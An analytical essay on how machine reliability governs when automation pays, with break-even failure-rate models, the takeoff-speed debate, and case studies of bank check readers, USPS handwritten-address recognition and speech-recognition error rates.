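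A machine can be reliable enough for a job before anyone can show that it is. If a machine fails in a share f of trials, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − f)^n, or about exp(−nf). This falls to 5% when nf is about 3, so 3/f trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below f. At that confidence level, demonstrating 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and each additional nine takes ten times as many. For 99% confidence, the required number of trials is about 4.6/f.

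Rabanser and colleagues ask for three to five nines of reliability in unsupervised, high-stakes work. To show that a system meets that standard, a developer would need between 3,000 and 300,000 faultless attempts at each kind of task, and someone would have to check the results.

To pass, the machine usually has to be more reliable than claimed. If its failure rate is half of f, it has a 22% chance of getting through 3/f trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it needs a failure rate of about f/28, which is almost one and a half extra nines.

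Repairing a machine that fails during testing can make more testing necessary, because engineers can't be sure that the repair did not add a new fault. For safety-critical software, Littlewood's conservative advice is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the trials since the last repair. A developer who replaces a language model every few months has a similar problem, because evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one.

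Applied to some of the targets that Littlewood lists, the 3/f rule gives these requirements:

| System | Highest acceptable failure rate | Faultless testing for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B's main protection software | 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands |
| Flight controls of an airliner | 1 in a billion hours | 340,000 years |
| Some railway systems | 1 in a trillion hours | 340 million years |

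Sizewell's original target was one failure in 10,000 demands. Experts decided that the evidence supported only one in 1,000, and a reassessment of the whole plant's safety found that this was enough. Littlewood calculates that showing the original target had been met with 99% confidence would take 46,000 demands without a failure, and engineers ran a test on that scale after the plant had its licence.

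No such test is possible for an airliner. Butler and Finelli consider a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A single failure would take over a million years to appear with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Extrapolating from earlier repairs does not help much. On the curve fitted to Nagel and Skrivan's program, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and the last would take 340,000 years to appear.

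Faster tests could help only with systems that receive few inputs. A system that handles one input a month could meet the target after about 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so faster tests would save little time.

Butler and Finelli conclude that regulators must either accept a weaker target or stop demanding experimental proof of the figure. Aviation has in effect stopped demanding proof, though its target, as Rabanser and colleagues note, is still one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The software guidelines DO-178B, published in 1992, set no numerical error rate because the committee that wrote them found no method that would give enough confidence in one. They specify how developers should write and check the software instead. In industrial safety, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse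 of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at its strictest safety level, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

Littlewood objects that good practice may be necessary for such reliability, but nobody has shown that it is sufficient. He accepts that the service records of recent airliners bore out their makers' claims, but points to the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers were no less competent. Even service records can prove only so much, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years to complete three billion hours. Airliners show that engineers can achieve far more reliability than they could have proved beforehand, though passengers had to trust the engineers' judgement first. Makers of driverless cars have the same difficulty proving reliability from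 miles driven.

### Waiting just below the required level

Rising costs slow the 22-fold fall in the error rate that raises success on a long task from 10% to 90%. If reliability grows with testing as in Duane's model, the time this takes depends heavily on the slope:

| Growth slope | Increase in cumulative testing | Time if cumulative testing doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22-fold | 4.5 years |
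| 0.5 | 480-fold | 9 years |
| 0.3 | 29,000-fold | 15 years |

These times assume that testing grows exponentially. If a developer did the same amount of testing every year with a slope of 0.5, and success reached 10% after the first year, it would reach 90% after about 480 years. For time horizons to keep doubling steadily, therefore, either effort must grow rapidly or new methods must keep reducing the effort each additional nine takes. Without either, progress would slow even if there were no single obstacle.

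A machine could then spend years just short of what its users need. Suppose a task requires 99% success and the best machine manages 90%. It will do well in almost every demonstration, and people may reasonably expect it to be ready soon. But with a slope of 0.5 and cumulative testing that doubles every year, reaching 99% takes six to seven years. When the machine finally passes the break-even reliability, its usefulness still has a kink, but then rises slowly, because success improves by only a fraction of a percentage point each month. A new method could end the wait much sooner and make the rise steep again.

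Requirements for proof can make the use of a machine jump suddenly even if its reliability improves slowly. If a regulator forbids unsupervised use until the machine has passed a long test, it may be good enough for years without replacing anyone. Once the regulator approves it, people can immediately use it unsupervised for everything the approval covers.

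## When handing over a task pays, and whether the gain jumps

Suppose a firm pays a person $50 to do a task, and a correct result is worth $100. A machine can attempt the task for $5, but each time it fails, the firm gets no result and suffers $50 of damage. If the person never fails, the firm earns $50 per task. With a machine that fails 10% of the time, it earns $80 on average (0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $50 − $5), so it gains $30 per task by switching.

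### The break-even failure rate

Each attempt by the machine saves the $45 difference in cost, and each failure costs the firm $150, which is the missing result plus the damage. The machine therefore pays if its failure rate is below

(h − m) / (V + L)

where h is the cost of the human, m the cost of the machine, V the value of a correct result and L the loss from a failure. Here the limit is 45/150, or 30%, so the break-even reliability is 70%. If a failure loses $10,000 instead, perhaps because the machine can send money to the wrong account, the limit is 45/10,100, or about 0.45%. A cheaper machine would hardly help in that case, because even a free one could fail only 0.50% of the time.

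People make mistakes too, and the limit on the machine's failure rate rises by their own error rate. If the person sends money to the wrong account 2% of the time, the machine can fail up to 2.45% of the time.

The comparison is different for work that nobody would pay a person to do. If a task is worth $40 but would take $50 of someone's time, the alternative to using the machine is to leave the task undone. Using the machine then pays if its failure rate is below (V − m) / (V + L), which is 39% if a failure loses $50. A fairly unreliable machine can therefore be used first for such work, without replacing anyone.

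Checking changes the limit much more. Suppose a $20 check catches every failure, and a person then redoes the task. The firm spends $25 on every attempt and another $50 on each failure, so the machine pays if its success rate is above

(m + c) / h

where c is the cost of the check. That is 25/50, or 50%. The loss from a failure no longer matters, because no failure gets through. Where software can do the checking, as when automatic tests run a program that an agent has written, c may be close to zero and an even less reliable machine can pay.

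A check that misses some failures is much less helpful when the stakes are high. If it catches 90% of them and each uncaught failure causes a $10,000 loss, the average failure costs 0.9 × $50 + 0.1 × $10,100, or $1,055. Before counting the cost of failures, the firm saves $25 per attempt, so it can tolerate a failure rate of at most 2.4%. The break-even reliability therefore rises from 50% to 97.6%. With a $50 loss, the same check would raise it only to 58%.

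### Use can jump while the gain does not

The firm can employ a person, use the machine with a perfect check, or use it without one. The table shows its best choice and how much it gains per task compared with employing a person.

| Success rate | Best choice if a failure loses $50 | Gain | Best choice if a failure loses $10,000 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Person | $0 | Person | $0 |
| 50% | Person or checked machine | $0 | Person or checked machine | $0 |
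| 60% | Checked machine | $5 | Checked machine | $5 |
| 80% | Machine, checked or not | $15 | Checked machine | $15 |
| 90% | Unchecked machine | $30 | Checked machine | $20 |
| 99% | Unchecked machine | $43.50 | Checked machine | $24.50 |
| 99.9% | Unchecked machine | $44.85 | Unchecked machine | $34.90 |
| 99.99% | Unchecked machine | $44.99 | Unchecked machine | $43.99 |

At 50% success, a firm with 10,000 of these tasks a month could switch all of them to the machine in a day. It would gain nothing that day, because at break-even the two choices are equally good. Each further percentage point of success then adds 50 cents per task, so the gain rises steadily from zero even though use of the machine jumps.

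The same thing happens when the firm drops the check. That pays once the failure rate is below c / (V + L − h), which is 20% if a failure loses $50 and 0.2% if it loses $10,000. In the $50 case, the gain is $15 per task just before and just after the switch, but spending on people falls from $30 per task ($20 for checking and $10 for redoing failures) to nothing. Profits would improve smoothly, while the workers would lose their jobs all at once. The earlier switch to a checked machine affects workers much less, cutting spending on people only from $50 to $45 per task.

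At Infante's translation firm, labour per book jumps to zero in the same way. But a firm that is free to choose stops correcting drafts when correcting them costs as much as leaving the errors in, so its profit changes slope at that point but does not jump.

Whenever a firm takes the best of several options, and the value of each changes smoothly as accuracy improves, the value the firm gets follows the highest of several unbroken curves. That line can have corners where the curves cross, but it has no gaps.

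The gain can still rise quickly after a kink. For a machine whose work nobody can check, the gain is (h − m) × (1 − f/f*), where f is the failure rate and f* the break-even failure rate. Halving the failure rate from break-even gives half of the largest possible gain, and halving it again gives three quarters, whatever the costs are. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that first half arrives about four months after break-even with a constant hazard rate, or six months after it on the Weibull curve with k = 0.6, so the rise would look like a jump in an annual report.

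### Jobs with weak links

A bad result at one step of a job can spoil good work at the others. Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, models this by multiplying the quality of the steps. Leaving out capital and the number of workers, which Kremer's full version includes, the expected value of a product is

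V × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where V is its value if every step is perfect and each q is the share of the value that survives that step. If a step either succeeds or ruins the product, q is simply the chance of success, and the formula is p^n with a different accuracy at each step.

In this model, improving one step is worth more when the other steps are good. In a ten-step job where the other nine steps have a quality of 90%, raising one step from 90% to 99% increases the product's value from 35% of the maximum to 38%. If the other nine are at 99%, the same improvement raises it from 82% to 90%. Fixing the last weak step therefore adds more than twice as much value as fixing the first, but the value still rises gradually as each step is fixed.

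*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among the steps. When a machine takes over one step, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better. Gans's example in *The Last Ten Per Cent* is a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and can take more care over strategy. Automating one step therefore changes the return to automating others, and Gans and Goldfarb find that a firm may have to automate several at once even if the machines improve smoothly.

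A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A worker divides the day among three tasks, and the quality of each is the share of the day spent on it. The day's output is worth $1,000 multiplied by all three qualities, so equal shares produce $37. Machines can take over tasks for $100 a day each. When their quality reaches about 49%, using one machine would leave the firm with $22 after paying for it, less than the $37 it makes with none. Using two would let the worker spend the whole day on the remaining task and produce $237, or $37 after paying for the machines. The firm therefore goes straight from no machines to two, and the value of its output rises more than sixfold while its profit stays at $37.

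Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, get a similar result from the time it takes to check work. In their model, a machine can do several consecutive steps as a chain, and a person checks only the final output. Adding a step makes the chain more likely to fail but doesn't make the check longer. The machine therefore saves more time when the steps it does well are next to each other. In one of their examples, a person needs five units of time to do a step by hand and one unit to manage each machine attempt. The machine always succeeds at half of the steps, but only 10% of the time at the other half. Ten steps would take 50 units by hand. With the machine, they take 30 if easy and hard steps alternate, but 26 if all the easy ones come first.

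Demirer and colleagues found some evidence for this in data on occupations and the use of Anthropic's models. Among occupations with the same share of steps suited to AI, people used AI for fewer steps where the suitable ones were more scattered. However, this result depends on whether the GPT model the researchers used to order each occupation's steps did so realistically.

Another of their examples shows how the cost changes as the machine improves. A job has a short expert step and a long routine one. The machine's quality, a number between 0 and 1, is its chance of succeeding at the routine step. Its chance of succeeding at the expert step is that number raised to the sixth power.

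| Machine quality | Cheapest arrangement | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Two people do both steps by hand | 18 |
| 0.25 to 0.77 | The expert works by hand, and the other worker uses the machine | Falls from 18 to 12.6 |
| Above 0.77 | The machine does both steps, and the less skilled worker checks the result | Falls from 12.6 to 2 |

At a quality of about 0.77, the last two arrangements cost the same, so the total cost does not jump. But as quality rises past that point, the total cost falls about 34 times as fast as it did just before, the expert's job disappears, and the other worker's hours rise almost fivefold.

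The example depends on the less skilled worker being able to check the machine's results accurately. At the switch, the machine gets both steps right in only 16% of attempts, so the worker has to reject about five results for each one accepted, including results where only the expert step is wrong. A worker who can't recognise mistakes in the expert step will let some through, and the firm will have to keep the expert until the machine is much better.

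In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) finds that jobs can change more than costs even without a sudden switch. While the number of jobs stays the same, a small technical improvement moves the boundaries between jobs roughly in proportion to its size, but the saving from moving them is proportional only to its square. A 1% improvement might shift about 1% of the work between jobs, and that shift might save about 0.01%. A change in the number of jobs reorganises the work all at once. Job descriptions and employment figures are therefore poor guides to how much better off a firm is.

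### What can make the gain itself jump

Even when a supervisor's cost is fixed, the gain does not jump if the owner can remove the supervisor at any time. The safety driver in a self-driving car, for instance, earns the same wage whether the car needs help every hour or once a year. The owner will remove the driver when the expected damage falls below the wage, and at that point the gain has only a kink.

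The gain jumps if something keeps the supervisor in place longer than the firm would choose. Suppose a failure loses $10,000 and the law requires a $20 check on each task until the machine reaches 99.99% success. The firm would have dropped the check at 99.8%. When the law lets it do so, its gain rises overnight from $25 per task to $44, because it saves the $20 and accepts only about $1 in expected losses, even though the machine has not improved since the day before. An insurer's conditions, a manager's caution, or a long wait for proof that a machine is reliable enough can have the same effect.

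Automating the last manual step can also remove a fixed cost. A night attendant with ten duties may have to stay for the whole shift as long as one of them needs a person. The owner then saves nothing by automating nine of the duties, but saves the whole wage once the tenth is automated too. If the machine for that last duty improves gradually and the owner can choose when to rely on it, the gain still has only a kink. The gain jumps if the machine goes from useless to reliable in a single release. AI models are released in separate versions, so some small jumps are unavoidable even when the long-run trend is smooth.

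The last manual steps may matter more for the whole economy than for a single firm. *How to AI?*, an essay on the economics of AI, describes simulations by Jones and Tonetti in which output stays limited by the shrinking set of tasks that still need people. If people still have to do 10% of the work, output per worker can rise at most tenfold, however fast the machines are. At 1% the limit is a hundredfold, and with no human steps it disappears. But a firm that only wants to produce the same amount as before has already saved 99% of its labour when 1% of the work is left, so automating the rest saves it little. The gain could be large for an economy that is short of workers and can sell much more.

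The firm's gain also leaves out the effects on everyone else. Suppose a failure does $10,000 of damage, but the firm pays only $1,000 of it. The firm will drop the $20 check once the failure rate falls to 1.9%. Its own gain does not change at that point, but other people start to lose an average of $171 per task. The total benefit to society therefore drops suddenly, even though the machine has been improving steadily and the firm has made the best choice for itself.

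### Whether slightly worse machines are already useful

In "Takeoff speeds", Christiano expects that before a powerful AI arrives, slightly worse versions will already have transformed the world. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives Christiano's definition of a gradual takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate. The essay puts Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff at about a third.

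In the break-even model, his argument works well when people can check the machine's work cheaply. If a perfect check costs $20 and an uncaught failure costs $10,000, a machine that succeeds 90% of the time is worth $20 per task and one that succeeds 99% of the time is worth $24.50. The worse machine fails ten times as often but provides more than four fifths of the gain, so firms will have used it, and probably several earlier machines, before the better one arrives.

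Christiano's argument is weak when nobody can check the work. A machine with 99% success would then lose the firm $56 per task compared with employing a person, while one with 99.9% success would gain $34.90. The 99% machine would come first, but nobody would use it. For Christiano's conclusion to hold, the earlier machine must also be above break-even on a good deal of work.

Differences between tasks support his case. Suppose the failure rates that firms can tolerate are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from 30% for some tasks to 0.03% for others. Each halving of the machine's failure rate then makes about another tenth of the tasks worth handing over. Total use grows steadily over ten halvings, even if firms switch each kind of task overnight. It would jump only if the machine became reliable enough for many tasks at once.

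Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a more abrupt change, replied that progress may look gradual on a measure chosen afterwards even if it did not look gradual at the time. The unchecked machine's potential customers, for example, see no benefit until its failure rate falls below 0.45%, while engineers who plot that rate on a logarithmic scale may see a straight line for years beforehand and so have some warning.

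When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay, Yudkowsky also objected that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come at a later date. The break-even model can't settle the timing, because it gives the order in which uses become worthwhile but not the dates.

A stronger version of the threshold view holds that the ability itself may change abruptly. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points to the difference between chimpanzees and humans, whose brains are three or four times larger. It argues that AI may have similar thresholds and that nobody knows how close they are. One objection is that evolution did not select chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI developers try to make every model useful enough to sell. This makes it less likely that models will spend a long time just short of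 a threshold without being useful, but it could still happen, because developers can't sell an ability they don't yet know how to produce.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) reviewed the arguments for expecting large discontinuities in AI progress. The organisation, which studies the history and likely future of AI, measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the past rate would have produced the same improvement. None of the arguments convinced it that large discontinuities are more likely in AI than in other technologies, where they are extremely rare, but it considers the question open.

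On that measure, a change in the rules can cause a large discontinuity in usefulness without a discontinuity in technology. If the machine's failure rate halves every year, it takes about 12 years to go from 50% success to 99.99%, and the gain from using it with a check grows by about $2 a year on average. The $19 jump when the law stops requiring the check equals about nine years of that past progress. So if discontinuities are rare in technical measures such as speed or accuracy, that is only weak evidence that they are rare in measures of use or profit.

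Some of the disagreement is about what "discontinuous" means. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls progress discontinuous if AI's capability or its rate of change takes a sudden step, so it would count a kink as well as a jump. It treats fast progress separately, since growth can become extremely fast without a break. By that definition, the gain from the machine in the table is discontinuous at 50% success, even though the gain there is zero and nobody would notice anything unusual on the day the machine reached that rate.

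The threshold view is strongest if many tasks depend on one missing ability. Suppose every long task requires the machine to detect when its plan has stopped working, and it does so only 5% of the time. By the O-ring formula, it can't succeed at more than 5% of these tasks, however good it is at everything else. If a new training method raised that rate to 95% in a single release, a large share of long tasks could become worth handing over at once.

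The size of the gain depends on whether people could have supplied the missing ability. If a person could check once an hour and notice that the plan had failed, firms would already be using the machine wherever it was worth that person's wage, so the new method could add no more value than the cost of those checks. This limit doesn't apply to work where people can't tell whether the plan has failed, such as research too complex for them to follow.

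## Handwriting recognition in mail sorting and check reading

Banks and post offices started using machines to read handwriting when the machines still failed on half or more of it. They could do this because of the reject option, in which the machine gives each reading a confidence score and accepts only readings that score above a cutoff. For the rest, a person looks at the image and types in the answer. A higher cutoff means fewer errors but more typing.

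### Choosing the cutoff

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the rule that minimizes rejections for a given error rate. The machine should reject a case whenever the chance that its best answer is wrong is above a fixed limit. The right limit is the cost of passing a case to a person divided by the cost of an error.

Suppose a typist charges 5 cents per check and never makes a mistake. If a misread check costs $5 to correct, the machine should keep only readings with less than a 1% chance of being wrong. If correcting it costs 50 cents, the limit is 10%. Now take 1,000 checks, of which 500 are clear, 300 are untidy and 200 are barely legible. The machine misreads 0.4% of the clear ones, 5% of the untidy ones and 40% of the barely legible ones.

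| Checks the machine keeps | Checks left to typists | Misread checks | Typing saved | Net saving at 50 cents per error | Net saving at $5 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | 500 | 2 | $25 | $24 | $15 |
| Clear and untidy | 200 | 17 | $40 | $31.50 | −$45 |
| All | 0 | 97 | $50 | $1.50 | −$435 |

Overall, this machine is wrong 9.7% of the time. Without a reject option, a bank that loses $5 per error could not use it until its error rate fell below 1%. With the strict cutoff, it already does half of the typists' work at a profit. The confidence score costs almost nothing, so relying on it is much cheaper than having a person check every result.

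As the machine improves, its error rate falls below the limit for one kind of check after another, so the savings grow gradually. This depends on some checks being easier to read than others. Keeping the error rate for five-digit amounts below a 1% limit takes about 99.8% accuracy per digit. If all such amounts were equally legible, the machine would reject every one of them at 99.7% accuracy per digit and none at 99.9%.

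Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejections. If raising the allowed chance of error per case from 4% to 5% lets the machine keep another tenth of all cases, those extra cases are wrong 4–5% of the time and add 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points of error. A bank could therefore estimate its error rate without checking any answers, provided the confidence scores are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the scores are inaccurate, and proposes separate cutoffs for different classes of answer. An overconfident machine keeps cases that it should reject, which is also a danger with language-model agents that judge their own work.

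### The banks' threshold for reading checks

Banks considered automatic check readers economically viable once they could read 50% of checks with less than 1% error, according to *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998). The paper breaks this down as 50% of all checks read correctly, 49% rejected and 1% misread, which means the machine misread about 2% of the checks it accepted. The system the paper describes was one of the first to cross this threshold on a realistic mixture of business and personal checks.

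The system reads the amount in figures and ignores the amount in words. It first finds the places on the check where the amount might be, then cuts the ink into pieces that may be characters and scores each piece with a neural network called LeNet-5. It then chooses the best-scoring string of characters that could be an amount of money. Its confidence depends on how far that string outscores the alternatives.

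A system can correct many errors in single characters when the possible answers are limited. If the answers must be words, errors in single letters compound much less, because most of the strings they produce are not words. LeCun and colleagues also built a system that reads handwriting on pen computers. Without a dictionary, it got 6.3% of characters and 17% of words wrong. When restricted to a dictionary of about 25,000 words, it got 1.4% of characters and 3.2% of words wrong.

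The researchers tested the check reader on 646 business checks that software had classed as machine-printed. It read 82% correctly, misread 1% and rejected 17%. Their previous system had read 68% correctly, misread 1% and rejected 31%. The new system cut the number of checks left for typists by almost half, at about the same error rate. Printed amounts are easier to read than handwritten ones, however. Also, 1% of 646 is only about six checks, so the true error rate could plausibly have been between 0.3% and 2%.

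NCR, a maker of banking equipment, built the system into its check readers, and several American banks began using it in June 1996. By 1998 it was reading millions of checks a day. (The introduction to the paper gives millions a month, but the abstract and the results give millions a day.)

A bank that bought a reader at the 50% threshold would immediately cut the number of amounts it typed in by about half, although its net gain would start at zero if that threshold was its break-even point. Each further percentage point of checks read would save another 1% of the original typing.

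### A weak reader in the mail

The US Postal Service (USPS) made money from a much weaker reader. It began research on machine reading in the 1950s, according to Hackaday, and by the early 1990s it had machines that read printed addresses quickly. For letters these machines could not read, it built the Remote Bar Coding System. A camera records the address, and a typist in a remote encoding centre, often in another city, enters it while the letter waits at the sorting plant. A machine then prints the matching barcode on the letter so that automatic sorters can handle it.

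USPS then added a second computer reader, which tried the difficult images before the typists saw them. The fast readers had about 180 milliseconds for each letter, but the second reader could take longer and try several methods on the same image. USPS's *Additional Remote Computer Read (RCR) Decision Analysis Requests* (1991), a collection of investment papers that continues to 1995, reports early results from competitive tests in 1992 and 1993. Two thirds of the test images were handwritten, and the machines read about 15% of addresses completely and another 46% in part. Partial readings also saved work, because a typist did not have to enter a postal code that the machine had already read. Altogether, the reader reduced typing by about a quarter.

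USPS expected to spend $9.4 million on 29 readers and save 2.4 million hours of typing a year by 1997, worth $42.7 million. It calculated a return on investment of 262%, or 170% if the readers reduced typing by only 15%. The readers were allowed to get the first five digits of the postal code wrong at most 2% of the time, which was about as strict as the 98% accuracy required of typists.

The reader was worth much less without people to handle the images it rejected. For a larger group of 120 sites, USPS put the return at 11–14% with computer readers alone, compared with about 27% for the full system if USPS achieved the savings it hoped for. Letters without a barcode needed slower, more expensive sorting. WhatTheyThink's *Improved Recognition Technology To Save USPS $92.5 Million Annually* puts manual sorting at more than $55 per 1,000 letters and automated sorting at about $5.

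At first, the system created jobs. The plan for the 120 sites added more than 20,000 work-years of typing and removed about 15,000 work-years of sorting. After smaller changes elsewhere, USPS expected a net increase of 267 to 2,964 work-years. The plan still saved money because the typists' pay was lower. USPS gave 70% of the typing hours to temporary staff, partly because it expected computers to take over more of the work.

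### Better readers and fewer typists

Researchers at the University at Buffalo developed the core of the first system USPS used to read handwritten addresses, introduced around 1996. Mayer (1999), in *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals*, reports that the computer readers sorted 2% of hand-addressed mail in 1997 and about 53% by mid-1999. USPS was aiming for 80% by 2001. An undated report by Tech Monitor gives a later figure of 86%, compared with 2% in 1995.

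The earlier tests included printed addresses, which may explain why their 15% is higher than the 2%. Tech Monitor gives a rate of 35% for printed addresses in 1995. If two thirds of the images were handwritten, the combined rate would be 13%.

USPS closed its encoding centres as the machines improved. It opened the first in Salt Lake City in 1994 and had 55 within three years, according to the Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016). USPS's *2001 Comprehensive Statement on Postal Operations* (2001) counts 30 closures between September 1999 and the end of 2001, and USPS's *Postal Operations* adds five in 2002. Later reports count 15 centres in 2005, by which time USPS had substantially cut manual typing, and 12 in 2006, when it was planning to close two more. Only the Salt Lake City centre has remained since 2014 (USPS, 2024).

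| Year | Share read by machine | Encoding centres open |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2% of handwritten addresses | 55 |
| Mid-1999 | 53% of handwritten addresses | 55 |
| End of 2001 | 85% of letters in the automated system (expected) | 25 |
| 2006 | More than 90% expected | 12 |
| 2024 | About 99% of addresses | 1 |

The later percentages are not for handwriting alone, so the table does not show how quickly handwriting recognition improved after 1999.

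The amount of typing fell even further than the number of centres. Typists processed 19 billion images in 1997, according to the Tribune. The last centre now receives about 2.3 million a day, or 840 million a year, about 4% as many. This is partly because people send fewer handwritten letters. But in 2001 USPS forecast that the number of letters needing a barcode from its system would fall by only about 17% between 2000 and 2006. It closed more than three quarters of the centres over roughly that period, so better machine reading probably explains most of the early closures.

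The University at Buffalo's *Commercializing AI Tech* says the system saved USPS $90 million one year after its introduction by processing more than 25 billion letters. At the 1994 estimates of $20 per hour of typing and 587 images per hour, $90 million would pay for typing in fewer than three billion addresses, so the software probably replaced a typist on only a small share of the letters.

### Where the change was sudden

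The rise from 2% to 53% of handwritten mail in two years is the clearest candidate for a jump. New software may have brought many similar addresses above the confidence cutoff at about the same time. But two measurements two years apart can't show whether the rise was a single leap or a series of improvements. The 2% also counts only addresses that the machine read well enough to sort, and the earlier readers had already saved typing by reading parts of many others.

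USPS's plans for later upgrades imply a much smoother relation between accuracy and labour. USPS's *Letter Recognition Enhancement Program Decision Analysis Request* (2001) estimates the typing saved by different improvements to a system that would read 85.2% of letters:

| Improvement in the share read | Typing saved per year | Return on investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 percentage points | 2.1 million hours | 20% |
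| 5 points | 3.1 million hours | 31% |
| 8 points | 4.9 million hours | 44% |
| 11 points | 6.9 million hours | 53% |

Each percentage point of improvement saves about 620,000 hours, regardless of how many points came before it. These savings are projected, not measured, but they follow from the fact that nobody has to type an address the machine can read. USPS planned to pay the contractor for each percentage point of improvement, with a bonus for reducing errors.

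The investment still had a threshold, because USPS had to pay for new hardware and software. Its estimates of net present value (future savings minus costs, in today's money) rise by about $33 million for each point of improvement. Extending them downwards gives a break-even improvement of about 2.4 points, below which the savings from reduced typing would not have covered the expense.

Across the country, typing work shrank over many years, which gave USPS time to plan, but people in a particular centre could lose their jobs all at once. In 1999 USPS planned to close nine centres, and its vice president John Rapp told Mayer that it could no longer afford to rely on workers leaving of their own accord as the workload fell.

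Deployment was more abrupt than the growth in savings. USPS planned to install readers at its first 25 sites within six months in 1995, when they could completely read only about 15% of the images. It could then upgrade the installed machines with new software, so their main improvement in reading came after USPS had decided to use them.

The final few percent have taken much longer. USPS expected the Salt Lake City centre to operate for ten years, but after thirty it was still open and had more than 730 employees. Rapp had suggested in 1999 that such centres might never become obsolete because computers could always fail to read some mail. USPS could automate the rest without solving that problem, since an illegible address on one letter does not stop a machine from sorting the next.

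## Speech recognition and the use of voice interfaces

When a voice assistant gets a word wrong, the user has to notice and then repeat the request or give up, whereas a computer that reads handwriting can pass a doubtful address to a typist. The word error rate is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. Sanders and Le (2004, *Effects of Speech Recognition Accuracy on the Performance of DARPA Communicator Spoken*) give the example of a system that transcribes "I want to recognize speech" as "I want to wreck a nice beach". With two substitutions and two insertions in five spoken words, the error rate is 80%.

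Google reported word error rates of 23% in 2013, 8% in 2015 and 4.9% in 2017, according to VentureBeat's *Has Google's word error rate progress stalled* (2019). If each word is wrong with that probability, independently of the others, the formula p^n gives the share of requests that come through with every word right:

| Word error rate | 3-word search | 10-word request | 100-word message |
|---|---|---|---|
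| 23% (Google, 2013) | 46% | 7% | Almost none |
| 8% (Google, 2015) | 78% | 43% | 0.02% |
| 4.9% (Google, 2017) | 86% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 37% |

Google's figures probably don't come from one consistent test, so they show that errors fell but not how fast. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2017 that the error rate had been 8.5% in July 2016 (SiliconANGLE, 2017), slightly higher than the 8% given for 2015. Google also told VentureBeat that errors had fallen by over 30% since 2012 (*Google has slashed its speech recognition word error by more than 30%*, 2017), which is much less than the 65% drop given for 2013 to 2015 alone.

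### The accuracy record

For about 30 years, speech recognisers identified sounds with a statistical method called the Gaussian mixture model. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, used a neural network instead and cut the word error rate on recorded phone calls from 27.4% to 18.5%. A reduction of a third was unusually large for a single change of method, but if word errors are independent, it raises the share of ten-word sentences without an error only from 4% to 13%. Google made the same change to its voice search in 2012 (Sak, Senior and colleagues, 2015, *Google voice search*).

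The best error rate on Switchboard, a set of phone conversations between strangers, then fell in smaller steps, from 14% to 8.0%, 6.6% and 5.8% within a few years. The last figure came from *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016), in which Microsoft researchers claimed to have matched human accuracy. To measure that accuracy, they had added the test recordings to the weekly work of a commercial transcription firm without telling it that they were a test. The firm's transcribers got 5.9% of the words wrong on Switchboard. On CallHome, which contains calls between friends and relatives, they got 11.3% wrong and Microsoft's system got 11.0% wrong.

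IBM disputed the claim. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) hired three transcribers who listened to each recording three or four times, and a fourth who checked their work. The best of them got 5.1% of words wrong on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's system came close on Switchboard, at 5.5%, but was far behind on CallHome, at 10.3%. The researchers also pointed out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the training data, so the systems had already learned their voices.

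Later in 2017, Microsoft announced that it had also reached a 5.1% word error rate on Switchboard. It listed noisy rooms, distant microphones and accented speech among the remaining problems. Three years later, the transcription service Temi still claimed no more than 95% accuracy, and only for clear, unaccented recordings.

By 2025 the main products differed little in accuracy. In *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound*, Wright, Liberman and colleagues (2025) tested commercial and open-source systems on nearly ten hours of poetry readings and discussions, recorded in widely varying conditions, and found only slim differences in word error rate. They also warned that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, sometimes hallucinates, producing text nobody spoke. Word error rate counts an invented ten-word sentence the same as ten harmless one-word errors, even though the invented sentence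 could do real damage in a patient's record.

### Why a wrong word is not always a failed request

The formula underestimates the share of whole requests transcribed correctly, partly because wrong words tend to occur together. In the "wreck a nice beach" example, one misheard phrase produced all four errors. If wrong words always came in pairs, about two thirds of ten-word requests would be transcribed correctly at a word error rate of 8%, instead of 43%.

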